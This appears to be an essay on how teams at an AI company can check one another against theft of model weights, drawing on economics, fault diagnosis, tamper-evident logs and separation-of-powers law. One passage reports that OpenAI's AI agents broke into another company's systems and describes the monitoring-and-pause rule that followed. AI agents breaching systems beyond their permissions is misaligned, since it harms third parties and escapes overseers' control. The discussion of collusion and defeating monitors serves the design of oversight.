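- The US Transportation Security Administration has projected images of bombs onto the screens of its baggage inspectors and smuggled weapons past them.
- Investigators from the Government Accountability Office smuggled nuclear materials across the American border to test the border patrols.
- Internal police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly selected officers to see whether they handed in the full amount.
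- Employers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, have mixed in images whose quality they already knew when they paid people to judge images.

These cases show that planted tests are practical, but they don't show that the employers paid according to Rahman's formula or that the tests greatly reduced misconduct.

The scheme also ends the regress. Suppose the monitor departs from his instructions. If the departure would change his reports in some situation, the owner can create that situation and make the departure unprofitable. If it would never change his reports, he still catches the workers' misconduct just as well, so nobody has to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to departures from the departure, and it ends because the monitor has only finitely many possible actions, so nobody has to watch him all the time. But the owner must be able to detect the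 workers' misconduct at least occasionally. If no check could reveal a stolen copy, for example, testing the monitor would not help.

The scheme has other limits that matter for an AI company. Rarer tests require larger rewards. If a violation is planted one time in a hundred, the reward for a correct alarm must be 100 times what would compensate the monitor for the effort of checking once. The worker who stages a violation can warn the monitor, and Rahman accepts that his scheme does not prevent this kind of collusion. The scheme also allows outcomes in which everyone ignores the secret instructions because everyone else does. Under the simple version of the deal, Bob would lose his wage if he reported a real theft on a night when Ann had taken nothing. A company would therefore have to reward any alarm that an investigation confirmed, whether or not the violation was planted.

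### Who would plant the tests

In Rahman's paper the owner stages the violations, a role that would naturally fall to the chief executive at a company. That would restrain administrators, but it would also give the chief executive an excuse. He could order an administrator to copy the weights for him and, if security noticed, say it was a test. Strulovici likewise says that Rahman's scheme is vulnerable to corruption between the principal (the person in charge) and the person being watched.

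Rahman also argues that neither the monitor nor the worker should set the tests. A monitor who employed the worker would have to pay for good work himself, so he would rather not verify it. A worker who tested his own monitor would cancel the staged violation to avoid paying the monitor for finding it. For a company, this means that neither the infrastructure team nor the security team should design the tests of security's check on infrastructure.

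The circle leaves two other teams that could run each such test. Legal is the natural choice to test security, because it already reviews security's case files. Under the division of work suggested earlier, legal's lawyers can't reach the weights, so they would need an administrator to copy a dummy file with a realistic name and size. That administrator would know about the test and might tip off a friend in security. To reduce this risk, legal could use a different administrator each time, or an outside contractor with temporary access.

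Before each test, legal should give safety a sealed and dated description of what will happen. If security raises the alarm, legal and safety open the description together, and if it doesn't match the event, everyone treats the event as real. The chief executive then can't dismiss a real event as a test unless both legal and safety go along with him. It is also harder for legal to neglect its duty to plant tests, because safety can count the descriptions it receives, which is easier than judging whether a colleague read a log carefully.

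Tests have drawbacks besides the staff time they take. Security staff may start to assume that every alarm is another drill, so the company would have to require a full response until someone opens the envelope. Testers also plant only what they can think of. An obvious copy of a large file shows whether security reads the log at all, but it is weak evidence of whether security would notice a subtle change to training data.

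Someone then has to pay for correct answers and penalise wrong ones. Rahman describes an arrangement with one monitor and two workers in which the payments among them add up to zero. The person running the tests gains no money from lying about the results, so Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor that person. This holds only if money is all that is at stake. A chief executive who wants secret use of a model has a reason to lie even if the payments balance.

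Teams can use planted tests to prove that they are watching, which partly meets the condition Hurwicz attached to his circle. If that condition is met, a finite number of teams can check one another without an infinite series of guards. But the teams could all neglect to run the tests, and nothing about a circle makes them settle on checking. That requires either people who would check regardless or someone able to punish those who don't.

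## Telling which team is at fault when teams accuse each other

Before anyone can punish a team, they have to know which one is at fault. A team can lie about the results of its checks, and a team under suspicion can accuse its accuser. Computer engineers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when they wanted the parts of a machine to test one another even though a broken part might report a working one as broken.

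### Machines that test one another

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966; journal version 1967) studies a system of units that each test some of the others. Each test result is either "faulty" or "not faulty". A working tester always gives the right result, but a faulty one may give either, whatever the state of the unit it tests. The task is to find every faulty unit from one round of results, knowing only that there are at most *t* of them.

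They proved that this is possible only if the system has at least 2*t* + 1 units, so that working units outnumber faulty ones, and only if at least *t* others test each unit. If fewer than *t* units test a unit, all its testers could be faulty, and nobody would have a reliable result for it. Finding one faulty unit therefore takes at least three units, each tested by at least one other. Finding two takes at least five, each tested by at least two others.

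A system could meet both conditions and still fail. In *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (1974), Hakimi and Amin proved that the conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other, as in any circle with three or more members. They also worked out what else is necessary when some pairs do.

Applying these results to teams is only an analogy, because the people in a team can be mistaken, frightened or divided among themselves. But *Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) similarly applies the 1967 model to government agencies, banks and hospitals that audit one another. In the paper, corrupt members can collude on their reports in any way they like.

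### Three teams, one of them dishonest

Take a circle of three teams, in which security checks infrastructure, legal checks security, and infrastructure checks legal. Exactly one team is dishonest, and the other two report correctly. Six patterns of reports are possible:

| Security on infrastructure | Legal on security | Infrastructure on legal | Dishonest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses | Clears | Clears | Infrastructure |
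| Accuses | Clears | Accuses | Infrastructure |
| Clears | Accuses | Clears | Security |
| Accuses | Accuses | Clears | Security |
| Clears | Clears | Accuses | Legal |
| Clears | Accuses | Accuses | Legal |

Each dishonest team appears twice because it can either clear or accuse the team it checks. Each pattern of reports appears only once, so the reports always identify the dishonest team. An accusation can be believed if the accuser's own checker has cleared the accuser. If the accuser were dishonest, its checker would be honest and would have accused it.

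Three reports can also combine in two other ways. If every team clears the next, either all three are honest or all three are covering for one another. If every team accuses the next, more than one team is dishonest. The same method works in the circle of four, provided only one team is dishonest.

The teams can do this reasoning themselves, so a circle with one dishonest member doesn't need a final overseer, at least for detection. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) describes a later version of the model in which the units collect each other's results and every working unit identifies the faulty ones for itself. A company could similarly send every report to every team, and each honest team would reach the same conclusion.

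### When an honest team makes a mistake

All this assumes that an honest tester always recognises a fault. *Hybrid Fault diagnosis capability analysis of Hypercubes under the PMC model* (2017) explains that the model also treats faults as permanent. Neither assumption fits teams well. A team may be honest in March and cover something up in April, and one dishonest engineer can work among thirty honest ones.

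An honest mistake by one team can cause an innocent team to be blamed, as well as leaving the culprit undetected. Suppose infrastructure has stolen a copy of the weights and security fails to notice. Security clears infrastructure, and legal clears security. If infrastructure then accuses legal, the reports match the fifth row of the table, and legal is blamed. If security has a 50% chance of missing the theft, infrastructure's attempt to frame legal has the same chance of succeeding.

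In *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't*, Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2018) call the gap between such models and real life "the elephant in the room". They point out that many honest auditors can't audit their neighbours accurately. Alon and colleagues left open how well detection works if honest members sometimes err, but noted that nobody could then be certain about any single member. Later researchers have built models that allow such errors. It would be sensible for a company to treat a pattern of reports as a reason to open an investigation, but not as enough to dismiss anyone.

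### Two pairs that accuse each other

With the safety team back, each of the four teams checks the other three, which is the most checking they can do. In this example, infrastructure and security have secretly copied the weights together, while legal and safety are honest. Legal and safety clear each other and accuse infrastructure and security, who also clear each other and accuse legal and safety.

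All twelve reports could be the same if legal and safety were the thieves, so nobody can tell from them which pair is honest. Preparata and colleagues used this symmetry to prove that 2*t* units are too few. Repeating the round doesn't help, because each pair can give the same reports again.

*The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) restates an exact condition that Dahbura and Masson found for telling rival explanations apart. At least one unit that neither explanation blames must test a unit that only one of them blames. In the four-team dispute, one explanation blames infrastructure and security and the other blames legal and safety, so no team is left to run such a test.

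An honest fifth team, such as internal audit, could break the tie, but only if there are enough checks. If each team checks only the next one in a circle, infrastructure is the only team that checks safety, and if infrastructure is dishonest, nobody has a reliable report on safety. Preparata and colleagues showed that five units can identify up to two faulty ones if each tests the next two around the circle, which takes ten checks instead of five.

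A company could also keep the plain circle of five and work in rounds. One round always identifies at least one of two dishonest teams, so the company can replace the people responsible, then repeat the checks. This leaves a dishonest team in place for longer, and it works less well as the circle grows. Preparata and colleagues' method needs a circle of 10 units to find at least one of up to four faulty ones, and a circle of 17 if there may be six. Alon and colleagues proved that in a long enough circle, corrupt members can stop anyone from identifying a single honest one, even if they make up only 1 percent of the circle. A company that adds teams to its circle should therefore also add checks on each team.

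### Records that no team can alter alone

Better evidence can settle disputes that gathering more opinions would leave unresolved. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a way for computers under different owners to prove which of them misbehaved. Each computer keeps a log and gives every entry a short fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Whenever two computers exchange a message, each gives the other a signed copy of its latest fingerprint. If a computer later rewrites its log, the log will no longer match the fingerprints the computer has already signed, and anyone can verify the mismatch.

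Suppose infrastructure and security claim that safety approved their copy of the weights and that legal then deleted the approval. Under such a system, safety signs every real approval, and legal's log store returns a signed receipt for it. If security can produce the receipt and legal can't produce a matching log, legal has tampered with the records. If security has no receipt, it has no evidence for its accusation.

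PeerReview works without an honest majority, as long as at least one honest party examines each log. An honest party can always refute a false accusation. In the four-team dispute, legal and safety could use this evidence to prove their case to an outsider who trusted none of the teams.

But signed records prove only what somebody recorded. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Likewise, a safety researcher can sign a false reason for running a test, and the log will show nothing wrong. The signatures also become worthless if the administrators of a shared identity system can sign records under other people's names.

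Whoever runs the log store can cheat more subtly by showing different teams different versions of the log. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling discuss this problem in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which describes public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They conclude that users still have to treat each log as a trusted third party. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft standard that has since expired, proposed that users compare the versions they have seen. Four teams could do this easily by exchanging the latest fingerprint of legal's log every week.

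### Who may suspend access

Even perfect evidence of a theft doesn't prevent it. Laurie and colleagues leave it to others to decide what to do about a false certificate. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that later proof is not enough when the damage is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money. Stolen model weights are just as hard to recover, so someone must be able to cut off access before the facts are clear.

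In PeerReview, computers can stop dealing with a computer they suspect until it answers their queries, but they treat it as faulty only if they have proof. A company could likewise suspend a team's access on suspicion but dismiss the team's head only with proof. It would still have to decide who can order a suspension and who can order a dismissal.

The company could let any team freeze another's access. One alert and honest team could then stop a theft even if the other three were colluding. Under the arrangement described earlier, security controls access rights, so the other teams would need a switch that security couldn't override. False alarms would cause unnecessary freezes, about four a year if each of the four teams has a 2 percent chance of wrongly suspecting another in any week. A dishonest team could also freeze the people investigating it. In the dispute between two pairs, each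 pair would freeze the other, and nobody could repair a failing storage machine.

OpenAI has a similar rule for its models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company introduced the rule after the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. When automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers what models do during training and evaluation, not accusations between employees, but it shows that a large AI company will accept some needless pauses.

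A company could instead require a majority of the teams to agree, which would make false alarms rare. If the accused team votes to clear itself, all three others must suspect it, and with the same 2 percent chance of error they would all do so by mistake in fewer than one week in 100,000. That figure assumes the teams err independently, which is unlikely if they all read the same log. Voting also takes time, and copying a file may take only minutes.

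The larger problem is deadlock. If legal and safety are honest and infrastructure and security are not, neither side has a majority, so the dishonest teams keep their access. Barring the accused team from voting removes the tie but rewards whoever accuses first. Legal and safety can accuse infrastructure and outvote security two to one, but if infrastructure and security accuse legal first, they outvote safety by the same margin and suspend an honest team. Five teams would avoid this as long as no more than two were dishonest, but three dishonest teams could suspend the honest ones without breaking the rules. Myerson's court of team heads has the same weakness if its members simply vote, although a court that examines signed records can do better.

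The remaining option is to send the dispute to a superior. A chief executive can break any tie, decide within an hour, and dismiss a team's head, which the other teams have no authority to do. The legal scholar Neal Katyal, who wanted rival agencies within the US government to check one another, also called for an impartial decision-maker to settle their conflicts. But the result then depends on whether the superior is honest. If he took part in the theft, he can side with the guilty pair, and no team can overrule him. Somebody must therefore check the superior, and somebody else must check that person.

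Even the mathematical models often rely on a trusted party. Jin and colleagues assume that a central agency outside the network receives every report and is not corrupt. They acknowledge that the agency may be corrupt in practice and suggest spending significant resources to keep it honest.

OpenAI also escalates decisions about the risks of its models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes the committee as a four-person panel that can halt a model's release. Chief executive Sam Altman has left the panel, which makes it more independent of him. Its chair, Zico Kolter, would not say whether it had ever stopped a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight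 a key part of their agreements with OpenAI, so state officials also watch the committee.

A company can combine these rules to give the superior less power. Any team could freeze access for two days, a second team would have to agree to an extension, and the superior would decide only on dismissals. In the dispute between two pairs, both would stay locked out until someone had examined the signed records, which would delay their work but keep the weights safe. The superior could not reopen access alone, but he could dismiss the head who ordered the freeze and appoint someone willing to lift it.

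## What gives a team the motive and the means to resist

A team that freezes a colleague's access makes enemies and may delay a launch, so it needs a reason to do it anyway. It also needs a power that the people it annoys can't take away. James Madison described both needs in 1788 in one of the Federalist Papers, essays written to win support for the proposed American constitution.

### Madison's conditions

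In *The Federalist No. 51*, Madison wanted to stop the powers of the legislature, the president and the courts from gradually collecting in one place. He proposed giving the people who run each branch the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are legal powers, such as the president's veto over new laws. He relied on ambition for the motives, because an official whose standing depends on the powers of his office will defend those powers.

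Branches cannot check each other if one controls the people in another. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and to depend on them as little as possible for pay. If the legislature could set a judge's salary as it pleased, he thought, the judge's independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". He relaxed the rule on appointments for judges because they would hold their posts permanently, and so would soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

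Madison also saw this method in all the "subordinate distributions of power" below the branches of government, where the aim is to arrange offices so that each checks another. He didn't discuss the teams of a company, but he thought the same policy ran through private affairs as well as public ones. But he called dependence on the people the primary control on a government, and rival offices only an extra precaution. Strictly applied, his principle would have had the people choose all three branches through separate channels. The branches therefore do have a shared superior, but it is an entire electorate, which can't privately give orders to a judge and a senator as a chief executive can to four department heads.

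A year later, Madison took a different position on officials within a single branch. When the first Congress debated who could dismiss the heads of the new executive departments, he argued that the president could. His reason, quoted in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), was to preserve a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers up to the president, and from the president to the community. A company's teams resemble departments more than branches, so applying Madison's idea of rivalry to them requires giving them an independence that he denied to department heads.

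### A test for a company team

We can turn Madison's conditions into questions about the head of a team. Madison wrote about salaries rather than budgets, but a head with a secure salary and no staff can't check another team, so the questions should cover the budget too.

| Condition | Question | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the head? | An executive whose conduct the team checks | Someone whom the team does not check |
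| Pay | Who sets it, and what does it depend on? | The same executive, according to the success of a launch | Someone else, mostly as a fixed salary |
| Budget | Who decides on staff and tools? | The same executive, who can cut them at any time | Someone else, a year or more in advance |
| Dismissal | Who can dismiss the head, and why? | The same executive, for any reason | Someone else, for stated reasons and after a hearing |
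| Power to block | What can the team stop without permission? | Nothing, because it only advises | A copy of the weights, or a colleague's access |

Whether a team meets the conditions depends on whom it is supposed to resist. In a circle of four teams under one chief executive, each team easily meets the first four conditions for resisting its neighbour, because no team appoints or pays the head of another. But all four teams may fail every one of those conditions if they have to resist the chief executive.

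Nor can a company just add up the answers, because a team needs both motive and means. A head of security whom the chief executive can dismiss at any time has little motive to resist, even with the power to revoke anyone's access. A lawyer with a guaranteed post but no power to stop anything has the motive but not the means. Legal is close to this position in the emergency request described earlier, because it can only review the copy afterwards.

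Protecting every head of department in this way would be expensive. Madison wanted the provision for defence to match the danger of attack, so a company could reserve the strongest protections for the few posts whose holders can stop or expose a theft of the weights.

### Whether people fight for their own institution

Madison assumed that an ambitious official will want power for his office. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson questioned this in 2005. A senator doesn't own a share of the Senate's power. If Congress wins a dispute with the president, she gains no money and may not gain votes, because her voters care more about what the government does than about which branch does it.

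Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that party loyalty overrides loyalty to a branch. A senator from the president's party benefits when the president succeeds, even at the Senate's expense, so Congress checks the president vigorously when the other party controls it and weakly when his own does. According to *Institutional Loyalties in Constitutional Law*, scholars in this line of research think the party system has left officials "largely indifferent" to the powers of their own branch. In Ferejohn's (2012) summary, Levinson and Pildes hold that the checks never worked very well. *Separation of Powers Metatheory* quotes Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule as saying that the separation of powers has "collapsed" because Madison misjudged what officials want.

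Company shares can give rival teams a common interest, much as a political party can unite separate branches of government. Suppose the heads of all four teams each hold shares worth $5 million, and a successful launch would raise the share price by 10 percent, adding $500,000 to each holding. The head of security then finds signs that someone has copied the new model, and a proper investigation would cancel the launch. Even with a $50,000 bonus for diligent checking, she would be $450,000 better off if she said nothing. If she takes her suspicion to legal or safety, the heads of those teams also stand to gain $500,000 from the launch, however well the organisation chart separates them.

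Owning shares gives the teams good reason to prevent a theft of the model's weights, but also a reason to keep quiet if one happens. If a theft would cut the share price by 20 percent, each of the four heads stands to lose $1 million. But once a theft has happened and only insiders know, disclosing it would bring the price down. Making employees hold their shares for years helps only if they expect the truth to come out in that time.

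People don't think only about their shares. Neal Katyal, whose proposals come next, cites the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit, and points out that Colin Powell acted differently as secretary of state than he had as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military post. A job determines what people hear about, whom they talk to and what they come to worry about, whether or not they profit from it. Lawyers can also lose their licence for covering up a crime, and many safety researchers took the job because the technology frightens them.

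These loyalties are real but hard to measure. Sunstein (2025), in *The Separation of Powers is a They, Not an It*, says the case for separating powers rests on judgments about how institutions will behave, which may be wrong. A company that doesn't want to bet on its employees' loyalties could pay the people who check others a higher salary instead of giving them shares. Like an opposition party, they would gain nothing from the launch. But the company might struggle to recruit them while its competitors offered shares.

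### Katyal's rival agencies

Katyal (2006), in *Internal Separation of Powers*, starts from a similar disappointment. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed open-ended laws and did little to supervise how President George W. Bush used them, which Katyal attributes partly to party loyalty. He therefore proposed second-best checks inside the executive branch, where everyone has the same superior. That makes his plan the closest political model for a company. It has five parts:

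- Agencies with different missions have overlapping duties, so that the State and Defense Departments, for example, have to persuade each other.
- The law requires the relevant agencies to review important decisions before the president acts, if there is time.
- Career officials have protection against reprisals, and a route to promotion that doesn't depend on political appointees.
- The president must report certain decisions to Congress and give his reasons.
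- An impartial Director of Adjudication settles legal disputes between agencies. The director serves a four-year term that begins under one president and ends under the next, and the president may remove him or her only for good cause.

The president could still overrule the agencies and the director, but Katyal wanted doing so to be uncomfortable. He had helped draft similar rules, under which the attorney general can veto a special prosecutor's plans but has to tell Congress. A company could easily copy this by letting the chief executive restore access that a team has frozen and having the access system automatically notify the board. This would not hinder the chief executive in a real emergency. It would be a restraint only if the board read the notices and acted on them, and Katyal admits that a Congress loyal to the president might do nothing even with plenty of evidence.

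Katyal's most encouraging evidence is about the careers of diplomats who dissent. Since 1971, American diplomats have had a Dissent Channel, through which any officer can send an objection past the ambassador to the top of the State Department. The department must usually acknowledge it within two days and reply in full within two months. Boards that include at least two outsiders decide on promotions, using only written evaluations. Katyal cites a count showing that all 22 mid-level diplomats who won an award for dissent between 1968 and 1992 later rose into the senior service, and half became ambassadors. Award winners are a favorably biased sample, though, and he concedes that some diplomats are afraid to use the channel. A company could still adopt the promotion boards, so that an engineer who reports her boss doesn't depend on him for her next promotion.

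Katyal acknowledges that overlap between agencies had a worse record. He thought a strong president could thwart two agencies almost as easily as one. When the White House planned military trials for terrorism suspects, officials hid the final details from both Powell and the national security adviser. In another case, the State Department did get a hearing. John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, had written that the Geneva Conventions did not cover certain prisoners. The State Department's legal adviser objected strongly and Powell complained to the White House, but the president adopted Yoo's view.

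Katyal puts much of the blame on the Office of Legal Counsel, which was supposed to judge legal disputes between agencies while also advising the president. He writes in *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) that "no one wants an advisor who has ruled against him as an adjudicator". Legal would have the same conflict in the circle of four teams, since it advises the company's executives, sets the rules for investigations and keeps the logs. Katyal proposed separating the two roles. A company could do the same by having one group of lawyers advise executives and another, under a different head, keep the logs and run the investigations.

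Presidents can also benefit from rivalry between their subordinates. Katyal recounts how Franklin Roosevelt deliberately gave officials overlapping jobs and used his own contacts among them, so he often knew more about a problem than the person he had sent to investigate it. Dwight Eisenhower preferred an orderly flow of reports and was typically the last in his office to learn the details. A company's chief executive may welcome rival teams because they keep him better informed, but having that information doesn't restrict how he uses it.

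Michaels (2015), in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, looks for rivalry between different kinds of people, with politically appointed agency leaders, an independent civil service and outside groups checking one another. Shah, in *Toward an Intra-Agency Separation of Powers*, reports Michaels's claim that the three form a "self-regulating ecosystem", which is close to the intended result of having teams check one another in a circle. For a company, Michaels's idea suggests that staff should be able to contradict the head of their own team as well as the team next to them.

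### The case for direction from the top

Elena Kagan, whom Katyal quotes at length, argued the opposite in 2001, before she became a Supreme Court justice. She argued that agencies left to themselves become inert, that only the president can change their work in a coherent way, and that the public can hold him responsible for the result. She acknowledged that her argument would be weaker if the rest of the political system failed to limit the president.

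Katyal answered that voters can't judge decisions they never hear about, and that presidents who will soon leave office care too little about what happens afterwards. The first point applies especially to AI companies, because outsiders seldom learn who used an unreleased model or why. But Kagan is right that somebody must be able to act when the teams deadlock. An override that triggers a report to the board mostly addresses this concern.

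Hamilton wrote that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", a passage the Supreme Court quotes with approval in *Slaughter*. After a theft, four heads of department could each say they had relied on the other three. This danger is greatest when a committee approves things jointly, and smaller when each check belongs to one named team and one person signs each approval.

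Katyal's critics also doubted that his procedures would achieve much. Christopher Yoo, a defender of presidential control over the executive branch, wrote *Can Interagency Dialogue Serve as the New Separation of Powers?* in reply to proposals to limit the president's discretion without breaching the Constitution. (He is not the Yoo who wrote the Geneva memo.) The question in his title is fair, because a president who must consult an agency can still ignore it. Elizabeth Magill, replying to Katyal, asked in her title whether process can cure substance. She had argued in 2001 that power in American government was already spread widely enough to prevent a dangerous concentration of it. Katyal thought that one-party control of Congress and the presidency had since proved her wrong.

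Magill's question also applies to companies. Making executives consult the safety team does little if they have already decided to launch. But a procedure that keeps the model's weights locked until the safety team approves does change what happens, because it gives the team the power to block a launch. The test should therefore include that power along with pay and dismissal.

### Removal protection in 2025 and 2026

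Two decades later, President Donald Trump severely strained these protections. *Checks, Not Balances* notes that Congress has long limited the president's power to appoint and remove officials so that agencies would be more competent and independent. The Supreme Court accepted such limits in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The president could remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

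According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Trump has dismissed dozens of officials who were protected from removal without cause since January 2025. ABA Journal describes a campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists. In March 2025, Trump removed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case.

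On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them, so its commissioners exercise that power. Kagan joined the dissent, though one can want presidents to direct agencies without believing that the Constitution forbids Congress to protect any of their leaders from removal.

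The Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now fire the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that these include bodies that protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe products. The Court did not settle what happens to lower-ranking officials, and the Research Service thinks the ruling may also affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants. Katyal's Director of Adjudication would probably lose the protection he proposed. That loss matters more than the presidential override he accepted, because everyone can see the disagreement when a president overrules a director, while a new director chosen for loyalty may never disagree.

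The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, ruling five to four on the same day that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, could stay in her post while her case continued, as Texas Standard reports. The Research Service says the Court upheld the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stresses the narrower point that the administration had not let Cook argue her case.

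An agency can also lose its strength while its legal powers stay the same, so a test that covers only dismissal and legal powers can miss the loss. *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution* (Zywicki, 2025) describes the administration's efforts to shut down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which included closing its building to staff and laying off as much as 90 percent of them. In July 2025 Congress nearly halved the bureau's budget by changing the formula that sets it, but left the bureau's powers and responsibilities alone.

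*Slaughter* interprets the American Constitution, so it doesn't stop a private company from protecting its head of safety by contract. But the dispute shows how slowly such protection can work. Fifteen months passed between Slaughter's dismissal and the final ruling, and in a company a successor could approve many requests in that time. Cook's position was better because she kept her post during the dispute. A company's contracts could likewise keep a protected head of safety in office, with full powers, until an independent hearing is over.

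The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts. It says the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. Such a requirement would help against a president who wants to use the commission, but would suit one who wants it to do nothing. The effect of a vacant safety post at a company similarly depends on the access rule. The vacancy blocks access to the model weights if safety must approve it first, but leaves the weights exposed if access stays open until safety objects.

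## Collusion and neglect between teams

A team whose head has a secure job and the power to freeze access can still ignore problems, even if nobody orders it to. The people it watches may pay for its silence or offer to keep quiet about the team's own problems in return. It may also stop looking because it assumes another team will catch whatever it misses.

### The price of a watcher

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) set out the standard model of how an agent can pay a supervisor to hide evidence. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, employs the agent to do the work and the supervisor to watch the agent. The agent knows something the principal doesn't, such as how easy the job is, and earns more while it stays secret. The supervisor sometimes finds proof, which the agent can pay the supervisor to hide. The supervisor can't forge proof.

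The principal can block this deal by paying the supervisor more for the proof than the agent would pay to suppress it. He can also reduce what the agent gains from the secret, so that a smaller reward is enough. Tirole assumes that the agent and the supervisor keep their bargain, although no court would enforce it.

Suppose an infrastructure administrator steals a copy of the model weights that is worth 100 to her. The security team earns 60 for reporting the theft, and she loses the copy if it does. If she pays security 80 to say nothing, both end up 20 better off than if security had reported her. Any bribe between 60 and 100 would benefit both. With only one watcher, the company can rule out such deals only by paying more than 100 for a report.

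Adding a second watcher raises the cost of buying silence. If legal also sees the theft and would also earn 60 for reporting it, the administrator has to pay each team at least 60 to keep quiet. The total of at least 120 is more than the copy is worth, so the theft is no longer profitable. In general, to make a breach unprofitable, the reward for each watcher must exceed the value of the breach divided by the number of watchers who would have to keep quiet.

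This works only if both teams notice. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing, both will notice one time in four. The other three times, she gets away with the theft because she has to pay at most one team.

### Outside auditors and divided regulators

Heavier penalties make a wrongdoer willing to pay more for silence, even though they look cheaper than larger rewards. In the model in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993), shareholders rely on an auditor to check a better-informed manager. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer the auditor, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent.

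Suppose the administrator in the example also faces a penalty of 50. She steals the weights hoping that nobody will notice, but both teams do. If she pays them 120 in total to keep a copy worth 100, she loses 20, which is less than the 50 she would lose if they reported her. She therefore pays, and the company never hears of the theft. To outbid her, the company would have to raise each team's reward from 60 to more than 75.

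Kofman and Lawarree also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. They show that the shareholders may do best to send in the external auditor at random. Suppose the administrator has paid security 60, and an outsider who always finds stolen copies might then audit the servers. The administrator loses on average if the chance of an audit is above 40 percent. A penalty is more useful here because she can't pay the outsider to avoid it. With a penalty of 300 for being caught, an audit one time in ten reduces her expected profit to zero.

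The model generously assumes that the outsider cannot be corrupted. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Under the White House Accord, the AI companies hire their own external auditors, who may want to be hired again the next year.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, found that dividing the job of watching a firm among several self-interested regulators can make collusion easier to prevent. As an invented example, suppose the theft leaves one trace in the access records, which only security sees, and another in the network records, which only legal sees. Hiding both is worth 100 to the administrator, but hiding one is worth only 30 if the other has already come out.

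A single team that saw both traces could demand up to 100 from her for its silence. Security doesn't know whether legal has found anything, so to be certain she will accept, it can ask for no more than 30. Legal is in the same position. The company can therefore outbid her by offering each team just over 30, a little over 60 in all, instead of the more than 100 it would have to offer a single team.

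Laffont and Martimort get this result only if the regulators make the demands and ask for no more than the firm is sure to accept. A greedier security team might demand 90 and risk a refusal, and then the company could no longer count on the saving. The example also requires that security and legal don't share information with each other.

### Silence traded without money

Two teams in one company would find collusion hard to avoid. Their staff meet daily and work on the same incidents, so each team soon learns what the other has seen. They also need each other's help. An outside auditor can write a damning report and leave, but a security analyst who reports an infrastructure engineer may have to ask him to repair a server the next morning.

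Every team also has lapses to hide, such as an account it left open after someone resigned or a log review that someone signed without reading the log. Two teams can keep quiet about each other's lapses, which leaves no bank transfer for investigators to find. They don't have to discuss it. Once security has let one undeclared login pass, reporting the next would raise the question of why it ignored the first.

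Two teams that watch each other can most easily trade silence about each other's lapses. Suppose each team has a lapse every week, loses 10 points if the other reports it, and earns 6 for reporting the other's lapse. If both report, each loses 4 points that week. If both stay silent, they break even. A team that breaks the silence gains 6 points that week, but the other team then retaliates, and both lose 4 points every week after that.

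Whether a team gains by breaking the silence depends on how long it expects to be paired with the other team. If the pairing has a 50 percent chance each week of continuing into the next, the expected future loss from reporting is 4, which is less than the gain of 6, so the team does better to report. At 60 percent the expected loss is also 6, and above that the team does better to stay silent.

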